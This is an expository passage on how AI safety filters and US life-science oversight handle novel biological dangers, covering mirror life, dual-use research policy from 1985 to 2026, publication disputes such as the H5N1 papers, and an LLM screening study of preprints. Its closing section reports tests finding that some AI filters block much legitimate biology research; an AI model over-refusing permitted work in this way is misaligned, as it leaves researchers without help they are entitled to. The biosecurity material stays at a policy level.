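Mirror life is an example of a danger that scientists recognised before official lists included it. The term refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Nobody has created one, but Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, think scientists might be able to in ten to 30 years. They also report scientists' warnings that such organisms could pose catastrophic risks to human health and ecosystems.

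Scientists called for a moratorium on mirror life in December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). *Mirror Life*, a Congressional Research Service briefing on how the US could oversee the research, also describes the call. Lists of regulated pathogens name organisms that exist, so a filter built from those lists would have had no entry for mirror life. The US policy of July 2026, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy*, mentions the "creation of mirror organisms" in a footnote.

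A company that waited for that footnote would have been about 19 months behind the scientists. Its staff write the rules for its classifiers, so they could instead have added a category as soon as the warning appeared. They would have had to define it carefully, since chemists also study individual mirror-image molecules as possible medicines. Such a category covers the period between a public warning and an official listing, but it does not help with a danger that nobody has recognised yet.

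A reasoning model might have recognised the danger without a category for it. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tested this just before the scientists published their warning. Twelve people with graduate training in biology tried to predict what would happen if somebody released mirror bacteria. Ten could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two had only web search. Esvelt graded their answers against the unpublished report. The Claude group averaged about 28 out of 100 and the web group about 43, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Material already on the web scored 36.

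Esvelt, one of the report's authors, then questioned the models himself. Sonnet scored 80, but Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, scored only 5. So Sonnet could reason about the danger when someone who already knew of it guided the conversation, but it did not alert the biologists who were unaware of it. Human reviewers might have missed it too, since most of the report's authors were sceptical at first.

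This small study of models from 2024 measured whether they understood the danger, not whether they would refuse to help with it. It leaves open whether today's models treat mirror life with caution. Still, a model that does not understand a danger cannot refuse because of it. Guidance made a difference to Sonnet, which is a reason to write a danger into a filter's rules once somebody knows about it, rather than expect the model to work it out in each conversation.

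### Flagging and certifying

Flagging unfamiliar content for review is much easier than certifying that it is new to the world, because a flag can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often. Suppose 50 of 1,000 biology requests involve something new to the world, and a rough check flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Reviewers would receive 135 requests, only 40 of which involve something new. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second look. If a flag led directly to a refusal, the filter would block 95 requests that involve nothing new.

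A rough check could be simple. Gupta and Pruthi found that a basic classifier could distinguish the titles of AI-written proposals from those of human papers with 94% accuracy, from their words alone. The classifier detected whether an AI had written the title, not whether the idea was new, but they suggest that such patterns could help flag work for additional review.

Novelty is in some ways easier to check in biology than in research ideas generally. Software can quickly compare the chemist's protein with public databases, and the lack of a close match is a good reason to flag it. The protein still may not be new, because a company may have made the same one and kept it secret. Even a new protein may do a job that known proteins already do. OpenAI's test for grading the novelty of computational methods has similar problems, though no user is waiting for its answer.

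A reviewer can avoid most of these problems by asking how easily the user could get the same help elsewhere. If a search finds the answer in a textbook, the help is easy to get. If it finds nothing, the reviewer still does not know that the content is new, but can reasonably assume that the help is hard to find, and that wrongly blocking or allowing it would therefore do more harm.

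## How life-science oversight rules treat new results

Governments had to decide how to handle dangerous new research long before AI companies did. US rules have rarely made novelty a reason for review. Officials have instead looked at which pathogen a scientist wants to use, what the experiment might do to it, or both.

### Open unless classified

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting American university research for military use. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, nevertheless kept most of that research open. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The results stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government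 must classify them, and it may not restrict unclassified work except as existing laws allow.

Agencies decide whether to classify a project before they award the grant, and so before there are any results. They also review grants periodically, but a surprising finding stays open unless somebody acts. This default is close to the lenient position on new content. The policy rested partly on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that universities and open publication were only a minor source of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. The study supports openness less strongly in biology, where a single result might matter more than a steady leak of engineering papers.

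### Experiments of concern

The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) is usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired its committee. The committee feared that terrorists might steal existing pathogens, and also that research results might help somebody create "novel" pathogens or entirely new kinds of threat.

Even so, the committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review because of their possible effects, such as making a vaccine useless or helping a disease spread, and did not ask reviewers to look for novelty. It included only experiments that were already feasible or that it could foresee, and expected that others would need to be added later.

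The National Academies committee called the stages of its system "filters". Scientists would flag their own projects, a local biosafety committee would examine them, and a national committee would take the difficult cases. Journals would check papers voluntarily. The committee preferred case-by-case expert judgement to regulation, and it opposed an official category of "sensitive but unclassified" research. It thought vague categories would scare scientists away from biodefence, which it considered a greater risk than the accidental publication of something dangerous.

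The plan built on older rules that came closer to treating novelty as a trigger for oversight. When scientists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, nobody knew how risky it was. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for experiments that used the new technique. NIH relaxed them as the risks came to seem smaller. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes "red tape for low-risk research". Supporters of temporary strictness can cite this history, but it also shows that a temporary trigger can last for decades after a technique stops being new.

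The Fink report also led to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government but cannot block research. The committee wanted the board to watch for dangers that the list of experiments had missed, keep the list up to date, and warn officials about worrying findings before publication so that work on countermeasures could start early.

### From named agents to pandemic potential

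The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 put the committee's idea into practice, the first for federal agencies and the second for universities and other institutions. A project needed review only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed effect, so the same effect in an unlisted microbe did not require review. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the listed agents, though many of these would not have involved a listed effect.

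In 2014, the government also paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Under new guidance in 2017, research expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" needed a department-wide review by the health department before it could be funded. Whether research needed this review depended on what the pathogen could do, so the pathogen did not have to be on a list.

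From 2018 to July 2025, NIH referred only four projects for this review, according to GAO. Scientists changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth got no funding. The number could be low because such research is rare or because officials interpreted the definition narrowly. GAO had already recommended in 2023 that the department standardise the terms it used to identify these projects.

COVID-19 exposed a weakness in the definition, which covered only pathogens that were both highly contagious and highly virulent. The virus did enormous damage while killing only a small share of the people it infected. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that NSABB's draft recommendations would have extended review beyond pathogens with high fatality rates. Even a test based on effects can miss a new threat if the people who wrote it had older threats in mind.

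The government merged the two systems in May 2024. The new policy brought more studies under review but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which carries a report from Science. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic" that the policy would not discourage useful research.

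People who had to apply the policy were less comfortable with it. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, describe a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's goals but said that it left key terms undefined and that two institutions could read the same rule differently. One said that those in charge of applying it "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants came by invitation, so the workshop does not establish how common these views were. Still, it took place seven months before the policy was due to take effect, when institutions should have been preparing.

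The 2024 US policy on dual-use research was due to take effect in May 2025, but there was little chance to apply it. That month, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (Executive Order 14292). Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most of it is routine.

The suspensions reached further than many scientists expected. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and didn't directly involve a pathogen. ASM (2025), the microbiologists' professional society, wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests. In safety-filter terms, these scientists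 thought the order was producing false positives.

### The 2026 policy

The policy that replaced the 2024 rules came out on July 28, 2026, and removes the list of agents. Under the text ASPR published, research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions.

First, the research must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes in a biological agent, or have "a substantial risk" of doing so. Broadly, these are making the agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, helping it survive or spread, changing what it can infect, making its hosts more vulnerable, and recreating an agent that has died out. Second, the research must be able to cause serious harm to society, for example to public health, farming or the economy. The policy expressly counts an information hazard as a possible harm, so a project can qualify because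 of what others could learn from it.

Most of the outcomes would have been familiar to the Fink committee 22 years earlier. The bigger change is that they now apply to almost any agent. The definition of "biological agent" even covers microbes that can cause "material of any kind" to deteriorate. Read literally, that could include bacteria that make our chemist's plastic-eating enzyme. Her project would almost certainly meet neither condition for a ban, but to get federal money, she would still have to consider the question and confirm her answer in writing.

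| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if an independent review finds that it does not meet the definition |
| Life-science research in "countries of concern", or elsewhere abroad by institutions or individuals of concern | Banned |
| Other potentially threatening research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

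The scientist reviews her own project first. If she thinks it might qualify, she and a committee of at least five experts at her institution analyse its risks and benefits. The funding agency checks their work and can flag projects they missed. If it wants to fund a potentially dangerous project, a single national board examines the full plan, normally within 90 days, though it can finish in 30 days or less if the work is urgent for an emergency or for national security. Each year, the board may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said their work raised no concern.

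The policy still relies on reviewers to foresee the danger. It treats research as having the "potential" for an outcome if experts would generally expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes they consider possible but highly unlikely. A harmful result that no one expected would therefore pass the first review.

The policy requires scientists to keep checking whether their experiments meet the definition. If an experiment unexpectedly does, the scientist must stop at once and notify her institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise or report it, the government can withdraw her funding and bar her from federal life-science grants for up to five years. Under this rule, new results get extra attention only when they also look dangerous. A filter that keeps checking an answer as the model writes it works on a similar principle.

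Computer-only research gets much more freedom. Scientists may use software to "design novel forms of biological agents" without breaking the ban, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent from such a design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the policy creates a group of officials to monitor developments in AI and biology but does not forbid the use of AI in risky projects. The government therefore generally permits research at the stage where AI companies apply their strictest filters.

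The ban also depends on federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, apart from rules on certain dangerous agents and toxins. The 2026 policy encourages private laboratories to adopt similar checks and sets up a group to consider further laws.

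### Reasons and objections

The government argues that some experiments are too risky, whatever they might teach. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He also wants every scientist to consider the risks of their experiments, even those outside the high-risk categories. HHS, the health department, stresses that vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests remain eligible for funding, and reviewers are supposed to weigh their benefits against the risks.

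Those benefits are hard to judge. When GAO interviewed eight experts about earlier gain-of-function research, seven said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. A review board could agree that an experiment would produce new knowledge and still disagree about whether that knowledge was worth the risk.

Critics object most often to the policy's wording. ASPR says the policy replaces "complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard", but ASM (2026) finds the distinction ambiguous between dangerous research, which is banned, and potentially dangerous research, which is reviewed. Suppose experts put the chance of a forbidden outcome at 5%. That seems "non-trivial", so the project needs review, but the policy does not specify whether it is also "substantial". Because the penalties for mistakes are severe,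 a cautious university might tell its scientists to choose another topic.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, warns in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, who had been hopeful about the 2024 rules, told Reardon she thought the new ones were meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases.

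Other objections concern the ban itself. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argues that ending this research would weaken preparation for future outbreaks. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asks which gap in the existing safeguards the new board would fill. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's strategy officer says the government should instead spend more on safe facilities and training.

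Officials had until mid-November to give research institutions guidance that may resolve some of the ambiguity. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until both the guidance and the review board are in place.

### Lists and outcome tests

Suppose a vet studies a mild horse virus that is on no official list, and her next experiment might make it much more harmful. Under the 2014 policy, she could check the list of 15 agents in a minute and carry on without a review. Under the 2026 policy, she would have to estimate what might happen, and a colleague could reasonably disagree with her. The list is more predictable but would leave this experiment unreviewed, while the outcome test could lead to a review only if she recognises the danger.

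| Rule | What triggers review | What happens with an unlisted microbe |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines of the 1970s | Use of gene splicing | Covered if the scientist uses the technique |
| 2012 and 2014 policies | A listed agent and a listed effect | Not covered |
| 2017 guidance | An enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Covered if reviewers expect it to spread widely and cause severe disease |
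| 2024 policy | Certain effects in a longer list of agents, or pandemic potential | Covered only by the second test |
| 2026 policy | One of seven outcomes, with serious harm possible | Covered if somebody foresees or notices the outcome |

Outcome tests also cause more false positives when officials are nervous, because almost any study of a disease could in theory lead to one of the outcomes. The paused tuberculosis projects may be an example. Combining the two methods doesn't automatically help. The 2024 policy combined them, and the workshop participants still could not tell what it covered.

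They asked for more precise definitions and practical examples. AI companies have an advantage here because their classifiers learn from examples. A trained classifier will apply a vague rule the same way for every university, though it may be wrong every time.

### Using the same rules for AI

Some researchers have proposed extending the dual-use research of concern (DURC) framework to generative AI. They rewrite NSABB's seven categories for language models and conclude that research on such models should count as DURC. They do not want to ban the research, but they hope the label would make developers more alert to misuse and that responsibility would be shared among the people who build, adapt and use a model. They accept that the rules could make it harder to publish open models and burden small research teams.

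This proposal covers research projects that create or change a model, so it is more like the thresholds at which Anthropic and OpenAI add protections to a whole model than a filter's decision about one request. A company can spend weeks testing a model before release, much as a review board can spend weeks on a grant proposal.

The comparison is weaker for individual messages. The national board has 90 days and receives a full research plan with the names of the scientists and their institution, while a filter has seconds and may see only a paragraph from somebody it cannot identify. NIH sent four projects to the health department in about seven years, but a popular chatbot's filter handles more than four messages every second. Reviewers can also ask questions and redesign an experiment, as they did with three of the four projects, whereas a filter can usually only allow an answer, block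 the message or send it to a weaker model.

Research rules also depend on scientists to report their own work honestly, and those who don't can lose their grants. This can work well with a professor whose career depends on federal money, but an attacker won't be applying for grants, and an AI company can usually do no more than close his account.

Trusted access brings the two systems closer together. OpenAI's general biology programme approves an organisation for the work described in its application, which resembles a project review. A company could also accept a university committee's approval as one of the credentials in Wybitul's scheme. The chemist could then show that the committee had examined her plans, and a filter would not have to infer them from a question about warm water.

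The government can leave computer designs unreviewed partly because it reviews the work before anybody uses federal money to make the organism. An AI company could rely on that later review for some users too. The review protects against a mistaken answer to a federally funded scientist, but not if the same answer goes to a private laboratory with no review committee or to an attacker working in secret.

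## What happened when new findings were reviewed before publication

Much of US policy on risky research grew out of arguments about particular papers. Their findings looked both new and dangerous, and somebody had to decide how much to publish. A safety filter makes a similar decision when it checks a model's answer.

### A result the scientists had thought unlikely

In 2001, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia published a paper on mousepox. They had hoped to develop a contraceptive for wild mice. Rappert (2014) recounts in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that they instead got a virus that killed many mice, including immunised and genetically resistant ones. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics worried that the paper would help terrorists overcome the smallpox vaccine.

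The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that the scientists had mentioned the possibility of a lethal virus beforehand, though people often describe the result as a complete surprise. The scientists had called it unlikely because mice in earlier tests had resisted the disease. Two committees reviewed the proposal and, according to Jackson, raised no concerns beyond routine containment. Jackson also pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus.

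The scientists foresaw the danger, but they and their reviewers gave it too little weight. Even the outcome test in the 2026 US policy might have missed it, because the scientists had called the result unlikely.

Before publishing, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the work. The head of their research agency also asked the Australian government, which had no objection because the experiment did not violate the treaty against biological weapons. This was an easy test to pass, since the treaty bans making weapons but does not restrict publishing papers. The Journal of Virology had printed similar studies in 1996 and 1998 and expected no trouble.

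The trouble came from the publicity. New Scientist ran a story to coincide with the paper, and Jackson thought the story sensationalised the work. The anthrax letters revived the alarm that October. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, said that alerting scientists to the full potential of their discoveries also risked alerting "the unscrupulous". If he was right, the press coverage may have created more of a hazard than the finding itself, which was less new than it looked.

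In *A tale of two studies*, Selgelid argues that some research should stay unpublished, but that scientists are badly placed to know which, and that nobody should trust a government to decide alone. The mousepox review supports the worry about scientists better than the worry about governments. The scientists mostly asked other scientists, while the government seems to have checked little except the treaty.

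### Old viruses and new knowledge

The 1918 influenza virus killed an estimated 50 million people and then disappeared. In October 2005, two papers provided the new knowledge needed to bring it back, giving its complete genetic sequence for the first time and describing a reconstructed virus.

The journal Science had already consulted senior officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH, who thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute, the US health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, also examine the work. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* describes publication as "nearly thwarted" by these late concerns. The board then unanimously endorsed publication.

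It is unclear how much the board's opinion mattered. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 5.0*, Donald Kennedy, the editor of Science, said the journal would have published the paper anyway, because the White House's 1985 policy left unclassified research open.

Two senior officials, Fauci and Gerberding (2005), defended the decision in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* on the day they announced the findings. They wrote that the techniques were "not new" and that anyone with the will and means could already use them. They also expected the results to help scientists notice if bird flu was becoming more dangerous to people. The first argument is weaker, because techniques can be widely available when the information they depend on is not, and the officials stressed that nobody had deciphered the whole sequence before.

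The same dispute came up over horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta published their synthesis of the virus in PLOS ONE in January 2018, hoping it would lead to a better smallpox vaccine. Critics charged that they had in effect shown any laboratory how to make smallpox, according to Michigan Public (2018). The journal's committee for dual-use research had approved the paper, partly because it considered the methods already known.

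Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, described their synthetic horsepox virus as the largest virus anyone had assembled. They also wrote that it showed "no viral pathogen is likely beyond the reach of synthetic biology". That conclusion was new even if they reached it using only existing methods. Withholding details from the paper could not have hidden the conclusion, because the press had reported the achievement in 2017.

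Other researchers thought the alarm was excessive. In Nautilus' *The case for more pox research*, the writers recall concluding that the work would not substantially raise the risk of misuse, particularly by inexperienced people. This conclusion is less reassuring about misuse by experienced people. Some critics also doubted the benefits, because it was uncertain whether horsepox would make a safer vaccine or whether anyone needed one.

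In both cases, one side judged novelty by the methods and the other by the results. A filter would face the same ambiguity with the chemist's enzyme, which could be new even if she designed it with software that thousands of people use.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, then reported that altered versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use to stand in for humans. Until then, nobody had been sure that the virus could adapt this way.

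The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board had no power over the journals (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but the papers were not published until the board changed its mind.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 2011 | NSABB unanimously advises publishing both papers without certain details |
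| January 2012 | The two team leaders and 37 colleagues agree to pause such research for 60 days |
| February 2012 | A World Health Organization meeting leads to a call for full publication |
| March 2012 | NSABB backs full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously, and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6 |
| May and June 2012 | Nature and Science publish the papers |
| January 2013 | The researchers end their pause, which has lasted a year |

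The board thought the main finding, that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, was important, and it wanted people to hear the warning without getting the details. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board initially thought the benefits of printing those details did not justify the security risk.

By March, both teams had revised their papers and answered questions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded that nobody could soon misuse the revised papers, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The other members concluded from Fouchier's paper that its viruses did appear to be both. They also doubted that the data would help public health soon, since existing surveillance could not detect a fast-spreading flu virus in time, and they worried that too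 much attention to laboratory results might distract scientists from more important changes in nature.

The 18 experts had two days, a classified briefing and the chance to question the authors. If there was a right answer about whether to publish Fouchier's paper, at least a third of them got it wrong. One unusually hard case doesn't show how accurate reviewers generally are, but a filter's second check would have much less information.

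### Two explanations for the reversal

The board said it changed its decision because it had learned more. The researchers had clarified their results, and unpublished data on the virus in the wild suggested that the findings could improve surveillance. NIH also cited this new information when it announced the recommendation. If the new information fully explains the change, the first decision was a false positive, and a second review corrected it within about four months.

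*One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a member of the board, who gave another reason. He said that redaction would not work because there was no good international way to send the missing details to people who needed them, "and no agency was willing to take it on". By his account, the papers might have stayed partly secret if somebody had built a system for sharing those details. The paper also reports the board's consensus that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed.

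Richards's *Flu Review Criticized* reports that Michael Osterholm, another board member, wrote to NIH in April 2012 to criticise the process behind the reversal. Someone leaked the letter to Nature, and Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* covered the dispute. His complaint makes it harder to assume that the second vote differed from the first only because the board was better informed.

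The votes suggest that practical problems were not the only reason. Redaction would have been just as difficult for Kawaoka's paper as for Fouchier's, yet the board was unanimous about Kawaoka's and divided about Fouchier's, so the content must have mattered to at least some members. But Berns's explanation has support too, because even the members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper agreed with the majority that a way to share sensitive results was critically needed.

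Each explanation supports a different approach to filters. If the board changed its mind because of new information, a company has reason to review uncertain answers again before blocking them permanently. If the board gave up on redaction because it had nowhere to send the redacted details, trusted access could provide a way to share them.

The dispute also led to a rule that counted one kind of novelty against research. Under a 2013 US framework for funding H5N1 experiments, the health department could fund work on a more transmissible virus only if such a virus could plausibly evolve naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Creating a pathogen that would never arise naturally adds a danger, and studying it prepares doctors only for a disease that nobody would otherwise catch.

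### The toxin that was not so new

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known. In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues, most of them at the California Department of Public Health, reported a type they had found in a sample from a sick baby. They called it type H, the first new type in over 40 years, and wrote that no available antitoxin could stop it.

The scientists who found a new botulinum toxin themselves proposed leaving out its genetic sequence, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. The Journal of Infectious Diseases agreed to publish the findings and withhold the sequence until an antitoxin existed. Its deputy editor knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons.

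The authors and the journal's editors had agreed on this decision themselves, but a commentary in the journal stated that a government committee had reviewed and approved the papers. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, corrected this on behalf of the US health department. Officials had talked to Arnon about his work, but they had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything.

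The people who could have tested the claim that the toxin was new couldn't get the bacteria. NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014) reports that the CDC first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. An NIH biodefence official complained to Arnon in 2012 that the delay left a possible gap in the country's defences unexamined. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, couldn't judge the claim because he could not get the strain or the sequence. A German researcher warned that laboratories would be unable to identify patients poisoned by the toxin. The journal's editors had expected the authors to share their material with reputable scientists.

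Once other laboratories had the strain, they found that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types. GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reports that Robert Tauxe of the CDC said it did not pose "a new, novel threat". Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew about the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014.

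The antitoxins had failed in the California team's own experiments, and Susan Maslanka of the CDC guessed that the team had used an older and perhaps weaker product. Scientists have generally identified new types of botulinum toxin by finding that existing antitoxins don't work on them, so the same test had made this toxin look both new and unusually dangerous. Both claims weakened when another laboratory repeated the test with a different antitoxin.

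California's health department said it proceeded carefully because it did not normally deal with findings that might affect national security, and because there was no immediate threat. That is a reasonable defence of withholding the sequence from the public, but a poor one for keeping the strain from the CDC for more than two years. In their paper on information hazards, Gregory Lewis and colleagues use the case to warn that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

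### Delay instead of suppression

Still, the temporary secrecy worked roughly as the editors wanted. The sequence stayed unpublished for 14 months and appeared after scientists had evidence of a working defence. Paul Keim, a former chair of NSABB, praised the journal for warning people about the danger without printing the details most useful to an attacker. But CIDRAP reported in 2015 that he thought the team could have shared the strain earlier and the sequence confidentially. Other scientists had to work out the sequence again, which wasted effort that could have gone into countermeasures.

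Keim suggested two protections against scientists who might use security as an excuse to hold back rivals. An independent third party could control access to the data, or the agreement could include a "sunset clause" that eventually required the data to be released.

One of the journal's peer reviewers had agreed that publishing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought a paper without it would have little value, and urged the authors to wait a year or two and then publish everything. Waiting keeps both the idea and the details quiet, whereas attackers can learn from a redacted paper that there is something worth finding. But waiting also delays the warning to doctors.

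Delay also gets harder to maintain. Arnon worried that hackers might steal the sequence and that anybody could request it under California's public records law. David Relman, a member of NSABB, wrote in the journal that withholding data can only delay its spread. He supported considering withholding in unusual cases, but warned that frequent or arbitrary secrecy would endanger research in general. An AI filter that withheld data on every unfamiliar protein would do so thousands of times a day.

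A company that wanted to copy the better parts of the botulinum case would need to decide what would make a blocked answer acceptable later, such as an effective treatment, and tell the user that condition when it blocks her request. It would also need to let qualified people work on the treatment in the meantime, which it can do through trusted access.

### Review before the work begins

Most of these arguments started after the work was finished. By then, the virus or toxin already existed in a laboratory, several people knew the results, and the researchers had strong reasons to publish. In 2012, NSABB wrote that institutions should identify problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready. The mousepox case shows that early review can fail too, but early reviewers can still change the experiment.

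In a more recent case, researchers took precautions at the start. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, posted a preprint about virus genomes designed by an AI model. Some of the designs produced working viruses. They were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, and the team worked with harmless laboratory strains of bacteria. The model's developers had also kept viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data.

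The genomes were new, so a filter that was strict about novelty would have had good reason to stop them. The team based its precautions on what the viruses could infect rather than on their novelty, which fits the third position well. These precautions limited the danger of this project, but they could not restrict another group that used the published idea with different data.

### How often reviewers find anything

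The famous cases are a tiny share of biology research. Rappert collected figures on how often journals noticed a security concern. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much worrying material appears on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review.

Sharma and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for words such as the names of regulated pathogens, which left 2,361 preprints. They then had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, score the newest 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, three times each. They flagged every preprint that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

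| What was screened | Number | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions to American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | 0.02% |
| Biology submissions to the Nature group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0.04% |
| The newest 1,000 bioRxiv preprints that matched the keywords | 1,000 | 232 | 23.2% |

The 23.2% flagging rate excludes the 95% of preprints that matched no keyword. If the remaining matches resembled the newest 1,000, the model would have flagged about 550 of all 52,713 preprints, or 1%. About half of the flagged preprints, 114 of 232, met the threshold for dual-use research of concern. Others were flagged under criteria for pandemic pathogens or sensitive technical detail.

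Even 1% is more than 25 times the rate at the Nature group, which rejected none of its 28 papers for security reasons. The editors may have missed a lot, or the model may have flagged a lot of ordinary disease research. It is unclear which, because Sharma and colleagues did not have experts check the results on a large scale. They stress that a flag does not mean a preprint is dangerous. For example, their system flagged a study of how a bat coronavirus might spread to other species, which is useful to know before an outbreak.

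The scores also varied between runs and between models. None of the 17 criteria reached the usual standard for reliable agreement when GPT-4.1 scored the same preprints repeatedly. The average score was 1.16 from GPT-4.1 but 0.19 from an open model that also judged the keyword matches. A company that switched between these models without changing the threshold could end up with a very different filter.

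The keywords are the more serious weakness for detecting new dangers, because they could have excluded a preprint about an unlisted threat before any model processed it. The study is more useful as a rough measure of how much published biology a model would classify as dangerous from the abstract alone.

### What the published cases leave out

Rappert points out that discussions of risky research keep returning to the same few experiments. Those are the experiments that somebody decided to publish. In the 1990s, scientists at a US Army laboratory accidentally made a virus that resisted a possible treatment, and they destroyed the whole experiment. The work became public only because their former commander, David Franz, mentioned it years later. Harold Garner's team found a way to trace laboratory microbes after an attack, realised that the information might also help attackers avoid detection,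 and sent it to some government agencies instead of publishing it.

Nobody knows how often scientists have quietly withheld findings. If this is common and usually works, a history of public disputes will make secrecy look less effective than it is. That history will also understate the drawbacks of secrecy if scientists often bury harmless or useful results.

No one can observe an attack that was prevented by withholding a finding. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the mousepox, 1918 flu, H5N1 or horsepox papers to make a weapon, which is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But such attacks would be rare anyway, and the papers remain available to people who may have better tools in the future.

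Claims about defences are easier to check than predictions of misuse. The CDC could test an antitoxin in mice, and the result changed what scientists were willing to publish, but no laboratory could have tested whether a terrorist would have used the sequence in the meantime.

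## What tests of over-refusal show

Researchers can measure over-refusal by sending a filter harmless requests and counting how many it blocks, though nobody can count the attacks it has prevented. In 2026, three groups ran such tests for biology and found that some filters block a lot of legitimate research. None of the groups tested whether filters block new research more often than old.

### Routine research and concealed hazards

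*BioSecBench-Refusal*, published in July 2026, tests AI agents, which are models that can open files, run software and work through a task in several steps. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks, 61 of which are routine analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 are fictional projects that look like ordinary research but contain a hidden hazard, which an agent can recognise only by analysing the data supplied.

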